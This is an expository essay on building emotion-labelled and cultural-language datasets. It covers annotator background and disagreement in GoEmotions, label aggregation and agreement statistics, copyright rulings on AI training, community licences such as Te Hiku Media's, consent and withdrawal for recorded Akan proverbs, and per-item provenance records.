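GoEmotions, the English dataset with 27 emotion categories, is a good example because its creators documented its making in detail. Its 82 annotators, all native English speakers from India, labelled 58,009 comments from Reddit, an American discussion site (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias et al., 2020). They had to identify the emotions each writer expressed, and could choose several labels or "neutral". They saw each comment without the forum's name or the post it replied to.

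The researchers justify their choice of annotators by citing a study that found Indian and American English speakers judge emotion along largely the same dimensions. But that study was about tone of voice, so it doesn't show that people in both countries understand the same written slang. The researchers do list the annotators' background among the dataset's possible biases.

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, had its own workers check 1,000 random comments from the dataset. They judged 308 of the labels seriously wrong. "Hell yeah my brother" had the label "annoyance", and a sarcastic comment about cold McDonald's food had the label "love". Surge blames the original annotators' unfamiliarity with American slang, sarcasm and politics, and the lack of context.

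Unfamiliarity probably explains many of the errors, but not all. One comment that calls two children repulsive was labelled "approval", which is wrong in any variety of English and looks like carelessness. Another, from a bodybuilding forum, says that a man's "traps" (his shoulder muscles) hide the sun. Americans who weren't told which forum it came from might have mislabelled it too. To separate these causes, researchers could have Indian and American annotators label the same comments, with and without the name of the forum.

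Surge also had a commercial reason to find fault. It asked its workers whether the existing label was reasonable, instead of having them label the comments blind, and it doesn't report how many people judged each comment or how often they agreed. Its team were native speakers of American English who use Reddit heavily. They are better placed to recognise a Reddit joke, but they share one background and might misread a comment written by someone in Delhi.

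### Whether a shared background helps

Neither group of annotators could ask the writers what they had felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 American social media users label 729 of their own posts with the GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each post. Three of them shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

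Annotators with a background similar to the writer's had an average F1 score of 0.32 against the writers' own labels, and the other annotators had 0.28. A majority vote of five language models scored 0.40. A shared background therefore helped slightly, but all the scores were low. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki and reported love, excitement and optimism, which a stranger could hardly have worked out from the text.

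When annotators in the same study were scored individually, similar annotators averaged 0.30 and the others 0.28. The gap was much larger for majority votes among three people, with median scores of 0.29 and 0, but a majority vote can easily leave a post with no emotion at all.

Annotators' accuracy can also vary with the writer's gender. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) examined a dataset in which people described events that had made them feel a particular emotion. Annotators chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% of the time for women's.

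Annotators' background probably matters more when the text is in a dialect that outsiders tend to misread. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American Vernacular English. For the dialect tweets, they used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak the dialect. Judged against those labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, wrongly found anger in 60% of the dialect tweets that had none, compared with 25% of the other tweets. The better models also agreed more with outsiders than with the dialect speakers about anger, disgust and joy.

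Three people cannot represent a community, as Dorn and colleagues acknowledge, and about a quarter of the dialect tweets had only one annotator. But the dialect speakers generally reported more anger than the outsiders did, so using their labels should have reduced false alarms. This makes their high rate more convincing.

### How five answers became one label

A dataset's final labels also depend on aggregation, the rule for combining several people's answers. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski traces what happened to one GoEmotions comment, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people labelled it:

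| Annotator | Labels chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | Excitement, joy |
| 2 | Approval, relief |
| 3 | Admiration |
| 4 | Gratitude |
| 5 | Approval, desire |

Demszky and colleagues normally used three annotators for each example and added two more when the first three had no label in common. To prepare the training data, they removed every label that only one annotator had chosen. In one case, that left "approval", which only two of the five annotators had selected.

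The annotators agreed more than this result suggests, since all seven of their labels are favourable and the rule counts joy and gratitude as no more alike than joy and grief. The rule also can't add a reading that all five annotators missed. One of Kucharski's readers heard mostly annoyance about the wait.

Kucharski compared each annotator's answers with the final labels and found that most matched them poorly. The researchers' model had an F1 score of only 0.46, but it predicted the final labels better than 87% of the annotators did. The model had learned to predict the results of the aggregation rule, while the annotators were trying to work out what the writer felt, so this doesn't show that the model understood feelings better than people.

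In the whole dataset, at least two people chose the same label for 94% of comments, but at least three did so for only 31%. Nearly 4,000 comments had no shared label, so the training data excludes them. Many of these are probably among the hardest to interpret, and a model trained without them has fewer ambiguous examples to learn from.

### Working out Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers often summarise agreement in one number, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

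*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

Suppose two people read ten comments and mark whether each one expresses grief. Both say yes to one comment, both say no to seven, and they differ on two. The observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20.

The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all 20, without replacement, are different. Four answers are "yes" and 16 are "no", so the probability is 2 × (4/20) × (16/19), or about 0.337. Alpha is therefore 1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.337), or 0.41.

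The two people agreed on 80% of the comments, but alpha is low because "no" was so common that they would often have agreed by chance. If they had both said yes to four comments, both said no to four others, and differed on two, they would still have agreed on 80%, but alpha would be 0.62. A rare emotion such as grief can therefore get a lower alpha than a common one, even if annotators agree about it equally often.

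### Three patterns behind a low score

A common rule of thumb is to distrust data with an alpha below about 0.67. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) examine labels that fall far below this. Three research assistants read Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and labelled 1,677 short passages, choosing up to three of Plutchik's eight emotions for each. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. The individual answers show three patterns that cannot be distinguished from these scores alone.

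Some emotion categories overlap. The two annotators who did most of the annotation chose the same first emotion for 42% of the passages, but shared at least one emotion for 62%. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual, which makes sense because a hostile passage can express both. When one chose fear, the other was more likely than usual to choose anticipation, but neither often chose both for the same passage. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation as alternative readings, as readers might with a passage in which a shark approaches a boat.

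Annotators can also understand the same emotion words differently. One of the two annotators never combined anger with joy, while the other combined them more often than chance would predict. They may have understood those passages in the same way but disagreed about whether someone can be angry and joyful at once. The second annotator also used slightly more labels overall, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers therefore checked GoEmotions, where they could compare dozens of people who had labelled the same comments. Even after adjusting for how many labels each person used, the researchers found that annotators differed in whether they combined related emotions such as sadness and grief.

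Blank answers can look like disagreement too. The third research assistant gave an emotion for only 184 passages. If a blank counts as "no emotion", this person appears to disagree with the others about most of the book. When the researchers compared only those 184 passages, agreement between the first and third assistants (F1 score) rose from 0.08 to 0.39. But agreement between the two assistants who labeled more passages also rose, from 0.38 to 0.49, so the 184 passages were probably easier than the rest, and the higher scores don't apply to the whole novel.

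Blanks can distort alpha just as badly. In the second grief example, suppose one person had said yes to five comments and the other had skipped all ten. If the software recorded every blank as "no", alpha would be −0.27, which is worse than chance, even though the second person hadn't judged any of the comments.

An earlier paper on the same labels, *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* by Öhman and Koufakou (2026), mentions another source of false disagreement. One annotator chose anticipation and fear for a passage, while another left the main box empty and wrote "pessimism" in the space for other emotions. The two readings are close, but they count as different when the score is based on the eight listed emotions.

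All three assistants were women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of the same research group. Since they still disagreed this much, a developer should not expect five people from Kumasi to agree about an Akan text. Disagreement between a Ghanaian and a Dane may also come from individual differences rather than culture, as with the morals people draw from stories.

### Recruiting annotators and recording their background

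The choice of annotators depends on what the labels are for. A Ghanaian bank that wants to know whether its customers are angry needs annotators who write as those customers do, but to predict how foreign investors will react to its announcements, it needs annotators who resemble the investors. For texts about a community's own feelings, members of that community are the best annotators to start with, as native speakers are for proverbs.

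Finding annotators who are native speakers can take extra work. *CULEMO*, an emotion test covering six countries, used at least five native speakers from the relevant country for each item. The crowdsourcing site that supplied most of them had too few Amharic speakers, so the researchers recruited those locally.

It is useful to record where annotators grew up and live now, their age group, their languages and dialects, and how well they know the source of the texts. The label "native speaker" alone is less useful, and would not have revealed the problem with GoEmotions, because its annotators were native speakers of English. Annotators' answers may be unreliable. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) reports that people outside the United States sometimes claim to be American to get higher pay. Paying everyone the same rate would remove that incentive, and a short test of local expressions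 could catch some false claims. Developers should publish backgrounds only in broad categories, because a detailed description could identify an annotator from a small town.

### Publishing individual labels

GoEmotions is a good model for how to publish annotations, whatever the faults of its labels. Hugging Face's *GoEmotions* page describes raw files with a separate row for each annotator's answer to each comment, an anonymous annotator number, and a column marking comments the annotator found too unclear to label. Kucharski needed these files to find out what the aggregation rule had removed, although Surge could criticise the final labels without them.

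Publishing vote counts is a reasonable compromise, but it loses some of this information. Jeon and colleagues assigned five of their 3,084 Korean annotators to each comment and recorded how many chose each emotion, from 0 to 5. This preserves more than a majority vote does. However, Öhman and colleagues show that quite different answers can produce the same counts:

| What happened | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
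|---|---|---|---|
| One person saw two emotions | Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion |
| People had competing readings | Fear | Fear | Anticipation |
| One person did not answer | Fear and anticipation | Fear | Blank |

In every row, fear has two votes and anticipation has one, so a majority vote would return only "fear". If a blank counts as a "no", the vote shares are also the same in every row, at two-thirds for fear and one-third for anticipation. If the blank is excluded, the shares in the last row become 100% and 50%. Researchers who have only the totals can't tell which of these cases occurred.

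An emotion's strength is also worth recording separately from its presence. In the English part of BRIGHTER, annotators disagreed about twice as much over whether fear was present as over whether anger was. But once they had noticed an emotion, their disagreement about its strength was similar for all six emotions.

### Telling an error from a different reading

Developers can keep disagreements and still remove mistakes. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each of their labels, then judge whether each label and its explanation made sense. They were labelling whether one sentence follows from another, but the method should also work for emotions. Someone who chose "relief" for the September comment could explain that the wait was over, and annotators who had chosen "gratitude" could still accept this. It is hard to imagine a good explanation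 for labelling an insult to two children as "approval". Explanations take time, so a developer might request them only for a sample or for the comments that cause the most disagreement.

Automatic filters are cheaper but can remove the wrong people. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested common methods on two datasets with known spammers, people who don't do the task properly. The methods often removed honest annotators with unusual opinions instead of the spammers. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their answers.

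Attention checks are safer because they don't penalise unusual opinions. Jeon and colleagues used checks such as an instruction to choose only "expectancy" for a particular question. Anyone who reads the question can pass, however they interpret the other comments.

### When a model needs a single target

Developers can keep all these answers in the training data even if the software must eventually make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pass a message to a counsellor. Emotion classifiers usually give a probability for each label, so a developer can train one on vote shares, such as 0.4 for approval and 0.2 for joy, and set a cut-off later. If the counsellors would rather read ten harmless messages than miss a desperate one, the developer can lower the cut-off for sadness without having anyone relabel the data.

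Öhman and Koufakou compared the two kinds of target using the labels for Hemingway's novel. For the yes-or-no labels, often called "hard" labels, they counted an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it.

| Training target | F1 score (higher is better) | Error in predicting vote shares (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.616 | 0.681 |
| Vote shares | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Vote shares weighted by intensity | 0.607 | 0.548 |

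Hard labels gave the best F1 score, as expected, since F1 is based on yes-or-no decisions. Vote shares gave probabilities closer to the annotators' answers. The differences in F1 are small and come from a single training run. The last row is also hard to interpret because, according to the later paper, the intensity ratings applied to whole passages and can't be tied to individual emotions.

Results from other tasks are more favourable to vote shares. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared them with majority votes on politeness, logical relations between sentences, and ambiguous pictures. Vote shares raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the logical task and made no significant difference to it on the other two. They brought predictions closer to the annotators' answers on all three. The paper reports an average improvement of 32%, but its detailed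 results give about 20%.

Some of the benefit in such studies could come from replacing bad labels rather than from preserving disagreement. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the two effects by first correcting the majority label and then adding the full vote shares. On ambiguous images, the second step improved accuracy by a further 4.0 to 7.1 points. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* by Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of 14 training methods on six datasets and found that methods that used individual annotations or vote shares worked best.

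Software that accepts only one label at a time can still use annotators' disagreements. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes drawing a label at random from the annotators' votes each time the model goes through the data. If three of five people chose "grief" and two chose "sadness", the model would train on "grief" about 60% of the time. On average, the training objective is the same as when using the vote shares directly.

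For most emotion datasets, vote shares seem a better default than a majority vote, but they are rough estimates. If two of five annotators choose "approval", the share of similar people who would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Vote shares can also leave a minority with little influence. If two of 20 annotators speak the dialect of a tweet, they cast only 10% of the votes, even if they are the only ones who understood the tweet. For such texts, a developer could use only the dialect speakers' labels, as Dorn and colleagues did, or calculate separate vote shares for each group.

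## Obtaining permission and sharing control

Annotators can give permission to publish their own labels, but usually not the proverbs, novels and stories they label. Who can give that permission depends on the material. A novelist or the novelist's heirs can license a novel. Nobody owns an old proverb under ordinary copyright law, but the editor of a printed collection may own its translations, its explanations and the selection as a whole. In many countries, a grandmother who is recorded telling an Anansi story has rights in her performance, and whoever recorded her may own the recording. Her community may also regard the story as its own and have rules about who can tell it and when, which most copyright laws don't recognize.

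Ghana's law protects folklore more than most countries' laws do. The Copyright Act of 2005 sets no time limit on protection of the country's folklore and gives the rights to the President, in trust for the people. Anyone who wants to use folklore in a way the Act doesn't exempt has to apply to the National Folklore Board. A developer who collects Akan proverbs in Kumasi should therefore talk to the Board as well as to the speakers. In 1916, the British colonial officer R. S. Rattray published *Ashanti Proverbs: The Primitive Ethics of a Savage People*. Its copyright has expired, so a company in California could still train a model on it without asking anyone.

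### Copyrighted books in the United States

US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two judges in the same California court applied this test to AI training. Both ruled that the training was fair use, but for conflicting reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". Buying printed books, scanning them and throwing away the paper was also fair use, since each scan only replaced a copy the company owned. Downloading over seven million pirated copies for a permanent library was not fair use. The writers who sued hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work, so the ruling doesn't settle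 cases where a model does.

Two days later, in the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but only because they had presented no evidence of market dilution, the harm he thought most important. A model that can write endless romances or spy novels may flood the market and reduce sales of books by human authors. Chhabria expected that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He also rejected Alsup's comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person with a model can produce countless competing works.

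Chhabria's focus on markets has mixed consequences for cultural material. He thought little-known biographies would probably lose more sales than famous ones, and the same might be true of a Ghanaian novelist with a small readership. But a community that has never sold its stories has no sales to lose, so a test based on lost sales would hardly measure the harm that the community cares about.

The *Kadrey* ruling also describes how hard it can be to get permission at scale. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, then found that publishers generally don't hold the right to license books for AI training. Individual authors do, and no organisation licensed those rights on their behalf. A developer who wants 50 Ghanaian novels should expect to contact 50 authors or estates.

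In July 2026, a judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims against Anthropic, which pays about $3,000 per book, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. The settlement included only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines, so a novelist in Accra whose publisher never registered a book there would get nothing for it, even if Anthropic had downloaded it. The $3,000 compensates authors for the piracy and isn't the price of a licence to train.

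A case about legal research is more relevant to proverb collections. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court judgments. Anyone can copy the judgments, but the legal database Westlaw adds headnotes, short summaries written by its editors. ROSS's contractors turned thousands of headnotes into questions for about 25,000 training memos. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. It also held that ROSS's use of them wasn't fair use, because the purpose was very similar to Westlaw's and ROSS hoped to compete directly with Westlaw.

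An old proverb resembles one of those judgments, and an editor's explanation of it resembles a headnote. Someone building a dataset can copy the proverb, but copying the explanation is risky, especially if the dataset competes with the book. Turning explanations into test questions may not remove the risk, since ROSS's contractors did something similar. The lower court found copying in 2,243 instances where the question closely matched the headnote but was very different from the judgment. A developer could likewise check whether a dataset's gist closely matches the editor's explanation but is very different from the proverb. It is safer to have native speakers write each gist without consulting the book.

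ROSS's search engine only returned existing passages. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, though lawyers expect its reasoning to come up in those cases almost immediately. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the writers who lost to Meta have asked for permission to appeal. In the New York litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights-holders, argues that a market for training licences already exists and that unlicensed training harms it. Chhabria had said that authors aren't entitled to that market. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the courts had still not settled the question in November 2026.

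### Text-mining exceptions in the EU and Japan

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Both cover only works that the person or organisation copying them can lawfully access. The first exception lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries copy works for scientific research, and rights-holders can't opt out. The second lets companies copy works too, unless the rights-holder has opted out. For online works, the opt-out has to be in a form that software can read. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs.

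How much AI training the exceptions cover is still disputed. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce, holding that the text-mining exception didn't cover lyrics memorised in a model.

Japan's exception is broader. Since 2019, it has let anyone copy a work for data analysis, even commercially, if the copying isn't meant to let people enjoy the work itself and doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Owners have no general way to opt out. Government guidance says the exception may not apply if a developer wants a model to reproduce the creative expression in its training data. A developer could therefore probably use Shigeru Mizuki's manga to teach a model facts about yokai, but would have a weaker case if the aim was to reproduce Mizuki's dialogue.

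In the EU, a community that owns the copyright in its recordings could opt out of companies training AI on them, but not out of university research. In Japan, it would have to show unreasonable harm. A community that doesn't own the copyright can't object under either system.

### Five instruments for communal material

*Traditional Knowledge Licensing and Labeling Website 1.0*, from the cultural heritage research project IPinCH, explains that many Indigenous communities need rules for recordings and manuscripts that differ from those of copyright or Creative Commons, the standard set of free licences. People have since tried several kinds of rules, which differ greatly in legal force.

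| Instrument | Who decides | What is binding | How a breach might come to light | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE principles for Indigenous data | Indigenous peoples | Nothing, unless a contract or funder requires it | Nobody monitors compliance | As guidance for dataset projects |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | The community that writes the label | Nothing, unless an agreement includes it | Someone notices a use that goes against the label | Mainly for archives and museums; a crawler can ignore them |
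| Te Hiku Media's licence | Te Hiku Media, guided by Māori custom | The terms that users accept | Account records, or a suspicious product | Yes, for speech tools |
| Nwulite Obodo licence | Whoever licenses the dataset | The terms of the licence | The licensor finds the data in use without an agreement | Designed for African AI datasets |
| WIPO talks on cultural expressions | Governments | Nothing until countries agree and ratify a treaty | It would depend on national law | None yet |

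The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. They respond to earlier principles that encouraged researchers to make data easy to find and reuse but didn't address who benefits. A developer following CARE would approach a community before designing the dataset and let it decide which uses to allow. But a company can say it follows CARE without doing any of this, so the principles are most useful as headings for a contract. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples has a similar limitation. TKRI's *IP Guidelines* (2024) points out that the declaration supports Indigenous rights without creating a direct way to enforce them.

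The organisation Local Contexts supplies Traditional Knowledge Labels. A community chooses a label and adapts its wording, for example to ask for credit or to mark a story told only in one season. An archive then displays the label with the item. The Passamaquoddy people of Maine have used the labels on recordings from 1890 held by the Library of Congress.

A label works if a person reads and respects it, but preparing text for training can remove it. Anthropic's engineers cleaned books by deleting repeated text such as headers and footers, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California, and this would probably have deleted a label at the foot of every page. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes a New Zealand government team that builds the licence wording into images, reports and videos so that nobody loses it by accident. This helps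 when people share a video, but a transcript would omit wording that appears only on screen. The dataset therefore also needs a field for the conditions of use.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has applied its own terms to AI for years. Under the *Kaitiakitanga License* for its pronunciation app, Rongo, the broadcaster becomes the guardian of the recordings people share (*kaitiakitanga* means guardianship). It can use them to improve its own speech models, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and support the Māori language. The terms draw on tribal protocols (Kukutai, 2024). Developers who connect their software to Te Hiku's speech tools may not use them for surveillance, tracking or building collections of Māori language data. Te Hiku Media also claims guardianship of models derived from its data, and considers an applicant's intentions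 before granting access.

These terms bind the people who accept them, and Te Hiku can close the account of anyone who breaks them. It has much less power over a company that copies Māori audio from the open web. OpenAI reported training Whisper, its 2022 speech model, on about 1,381 hours of audio classified as Māori. Some of that audio may have been mislabelled, because software identified the language. Te Hiku objected publicly.

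Te Hiku Media calls its licence a "living license" that will change over time. This lets the broadcaster respond to uses nobody foresaw, but people who share recordings today can't know what the terms will be in five years. A few permanent promises, such as never selling the recordings, would give them more certainty.

The Nwulite Obodo licence focuses more on who profits. Researchers at the University of Pretoria drafted it, and its Igbo name means roughly "raise up the community". It gives users in Africa and other developing countries broad free permission, while users in wealthy countries have to agree to give something back. A start-up in Lagos can therefore use a speech dataset without paying what Google would. But the licensor may be a university or a company, so the licence alone doesn't guarantee that the money reaches the speakers. A multinational could also try to get the free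 terms through an office in Nairobi, so the licensor would need to find out who was actually using the data.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, is the main place where governments could agree on rules that bind people who never signed a licence. Its member states have discussed traditional cultural expressions, such as stories, songs and designs, for over two decades. The treaty they adopted in 2024 instead covers patents based on genetic resources and related traditional knowledge. Governments disagree about whether protection for cultural expressions should be a full property right and how much should stay free for everyone to use. Until they settle this, a community's best protection outside its own country is usually a contract.

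### Asking to train on recordings of elders' sayings

Suppose a developer wants to use 40 hours of a radio station's recordings from the 1990s, in which elders from a town near Kumasi explain Akan proverbs. The station may own the recordings, so the developer needs its permission. The elders, or their families, should decide whether the developer can use the elders' voices and performances. The town's traditional council can say whether any of the sayings are restricted, and the National Folklore Board can explain what Ghanaian law requires.

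The elders agreed to speak on the radio, but they could not have known that a company might use their voices to build an AI system. The developer should therefore ask their families for permission, even though it would be easier to pay the station and start training. If nobody can find an elder's family, the developer should leave out that recording and ask living speakers for the same sayings.

The request should list each use separately, so that people can agree to some and refuse others.

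| Use | A possible reason to refuse | What withdrawal could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the recordings | Staff might reuse them for another project | Deletion of every copy the developer can find |
| Looking up a saying when a user asks about it | It might appear in a disrespectful answer | Removal the same day |
| Training a language model on transcripts | The model might repeat a saying without its context | Exclusion from later models; removal from the current one is uncertain |
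| Training a model to speak in an elder's voice | Strangers could make a dead man say anything | An end to the voice service, and deletion of the voice model |
| Publishing the dataset | Anyone could copy it | No further downloads, but no way to recall earlier ones |

The elders might allow the second and third uses and refuse the rest. They might also hold back particular sayings, such as ones used only at a chief's funeral. The developer shouldn't demand a reason, because explaining why a saying is secret can reveal part of it.

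The agreement also has to say how long the developer can keep the files. Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template*, written for Māori cultural and map data in New Zealand, restricts both outside use and retention. Retention needs its own clause because a developer may keep files it doesn't use for training. Anthropic, for example, saw no compelling reason to delete a book from its library, even one it would never train on.

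In return, the town might receive money, credit or something it can use. A proportional share of revenue could be worth very little. Transcripts of the 40 hours might contain 500,000 tokens. If the training set has 2 trillion tokens and revenue is $1 billion, the whole town's share would be $250. It would be better to offer a fixed payment, cleaned-up copies of the recordings and paid transcription work for local people. The town might also want free use of any speech recognition tool the developer builds for Akan. The families and the council should agree on how to divide the benefits before the first payment arrives.

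The town will need a way to check whether the developer keeps its promises. Asking the model to complete a proverb proves little if the proverb is also online. It is better evidence if the model reproduces one elder's unusual remark word for word. Even then, a small town would struggle to prove much in court. In *Bartz*, Anthropic gave the plaintiffs a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its training data, then took it back, and the two sides were still arguing about it when the judge ruled. The contract should therefore let an independent auditor inspect the developer's records.

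### Withdrawing permission after training

Withdrawal is simple before training starts, because the developer can delete the recordings. After training, deleting them doesn't remove what the model has learned. The developer could retrain the model without them, but this might cost many millions of dollars for a large model, and few companies would do it for one town.

"Unlearning" methods adjust a finished model so that it no longer produces chosen material. They take less computation than retraining, but researchers have recovered supposedly removed material from several such models. A user may get around a filter that blocks certain answers by asking in another language. A model may also have learned the same proverb from Rattray's book, so removing every trace of the recordings wouldn't remove the proverb.

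A developer who expects withdrawals can keep the town's material out of the main model, either by storing it in a searchable collection or by using it to train a separate module that the developer can later remove. FlexOlmo, a design that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes the second approach and lets data owners remove their modules. Removing a module only works if the developer hasn't also released the model for download, since people could keep using their copies.

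The consent form should describe all this in ordinary language. "You can withdraw at any time" is misleading if the developer means only that it won't use the recordings again. An accurate version might commit the developer to deleting the files within 30 days, removing the sayings from the searchable collection, and leaving them out of all future models. It should also say that current models may still contain something learned from the recordings or sayings. Some elders will refuse when they read that, and they have the right to.

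### Protection and absence from models

Te Hiku Media restricts access to its tools, data and knowledge through a licence because it argues that simply opening them up would allow Māori to be colonised again in digital form. A large company could use free recordings to build a Māori speech product, then sell it back to the people who made the recordings. Restrictions give a small organisation time to build its own tools, hire local people and decide what the technology is for. Te Hiku's apps show that a community can refuse to give its data to a technology company and still develop AI.

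But most communities don't have a broadcaster with its own engineers, and many of their members already use the large commercial models. If a community withholds its proverbs, a teenager who asks one of those models about them may get Rattray's version or an invented one, and can't tell that the answer is poor because the community chose not to share. Restrictions can also shut out people the community would like to help, such as a Ghanaian teacher making a free reading app.

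A refusal is easiest to justify for secret or sacred material, because the community wants it kept out of public models. For everyday proverbs that are already in books and on websites, withholding good explanations mostly makes the model less accurate. A community may still prefer to wait for better terms, and it shouldn't have to accept bad ones to avoid being misrepresented. If it has no objection in principle, it could start by letting the developer's model look up its explanations without being trained on them. The teenager would get a good answer, and the community could end the arrangement if it went badly.

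### Who may speak for a community

All of these arrangements depend on someone having the authority to agree. Te Whata's *Terms of use*, for a data platform serving iwi (Māori tribes), provide for an authorised "Iwi Information Manager" to act for each iwi. This gives the platform a clear contact, but an application can't settle a dispute within the iwi about who should have the role. The New Zealand government team relies on whoever is responsible for developing the content to decide, in line with Māori custom, whether it counts as Māori knowledge. This is quick, but an elder might disagree with the decision.

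People also disagree about the licences themselves. Karaitiana Taiuru argues that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have typically ignored traditional Māori models of ownership and relied on Eurocentric views of Māori society. He proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's original one. An outside developer is poorly placed to decide which licence is most faithful to Māori tradition, and shouldn't choose one for convenience.

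In Ghana, the President holds the legal rights in folklore, a traditional council may claim authority over a town's sayings, and a family may say that a particular story is theirs. Akan speakers in Côte d'Ivoire use some of the same proverbs but have no say in these decisions, and women and younger people may have had none either. No single person or body can consent for everyone, so a developer should publish who was asked and what they agreed to, then allow a few months for objections before training begins.

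If people seriously dispute whether a saying is secret, the developer should leave it out for now, because adding a saying to a later model is much easier than removing one. This rule shouldn't let people veto any saying they dislike. A chief might object to a proverb that mocks greedy chiefs, but if people say it openly in the market, a speaker who wants to contribute it should be able to.

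## Recording where material came from and how good it is

Provenance is the recorded history of an item: who said or wrote it, where and when, who collected it, and what anyone changed afterwards. Developers also need to record the permission a family gave, the meaning a speaker explained and the page a collector copied. If a developer leaves out a saying because people dispute whether it is secret, someone has to write that down, or a colleague may add it back a year later. All of this has to be recorded before training, because developers can't recover it from a finished model. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's parameters don't link back to its training data, and that the major developers keep their data sources secret.

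### A record for each item

A May 2011 booklet on the website African Proverbs, Sayings and Stories collects proverbs of the people of Kara, a small island in Lake Victoria. It names Mtesiga Felisiani Mtwale, who recalled the proverbs in the Kara language; Joseph Nkumbulwa, the catechist who explained them and translated them into Swahili; and Pascal Durand, the priest who translated them into English and French. The proverbs are numbered, so anyone who doubts an English version can trace it back through the Swahili to the man who recalled it.

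African Proverbs, Sayings and Stories discusses corruption and the teaching of Jesus in its commentary on number 29. A dataset should store this commentary as a later Christian reading, separately from what Nkumbulwa wrote.

A saying may have several sources, and short codes are convenient for listing them. The University of Illinois' *Swahili Proverbs* gives four source codes for "One stone will not support a cooking pot", which people use to encourage cooperation, and a separate key shows which book or person each code stands for. The entry keeps the Swahili wording next to the English. A dataset could add the date and place of each source, a summary of the saying's meaning and who wrote that summary, the conditions of use, and any change to the spelling.

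Emotion labels need a record of how they were made, too. For the label "annoyance" on "hell yeah my brother", a useful record would include the text as the annotator saw it, any context, the list of emotions on offer and the language of the instructions. It would also include the annotator's anonymous ID, every answer, including blanks, and the rule for combining the answers into one label. Someone checking the label later could then tell a careless answer from a reasonable one given without enough context.

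### What datasheets, data statements and the EU summary miss

Most documentation describes a whole dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for this, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. The form covers the dataset's purpose and contents, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends refusing to register any training dataset that lacks a datasheet.

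Dataset creators often leave out the documentation that matters most for proverbs. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that they were most likely to describe a dataset's uses and least likely to describe how they had collected and processed the data. Even a complete datasheet answers each question only once for the whole dataset. For example, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists the question of whether the data came directly from people or through third parties. For a collection that is half interviews and half web pages, the answer is "both", which doesn't show where any particular proverb came from.

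In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements specifically for language data. A data statement describes the language variety, the backgrounds of the speakers and annotators, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. One for GoEmotions would have drawn attention to its Indian annotators and its texts from an American website. But data statements describe annotators as a group, so a reader still couldn't tell who had chosen the label "annoyance".

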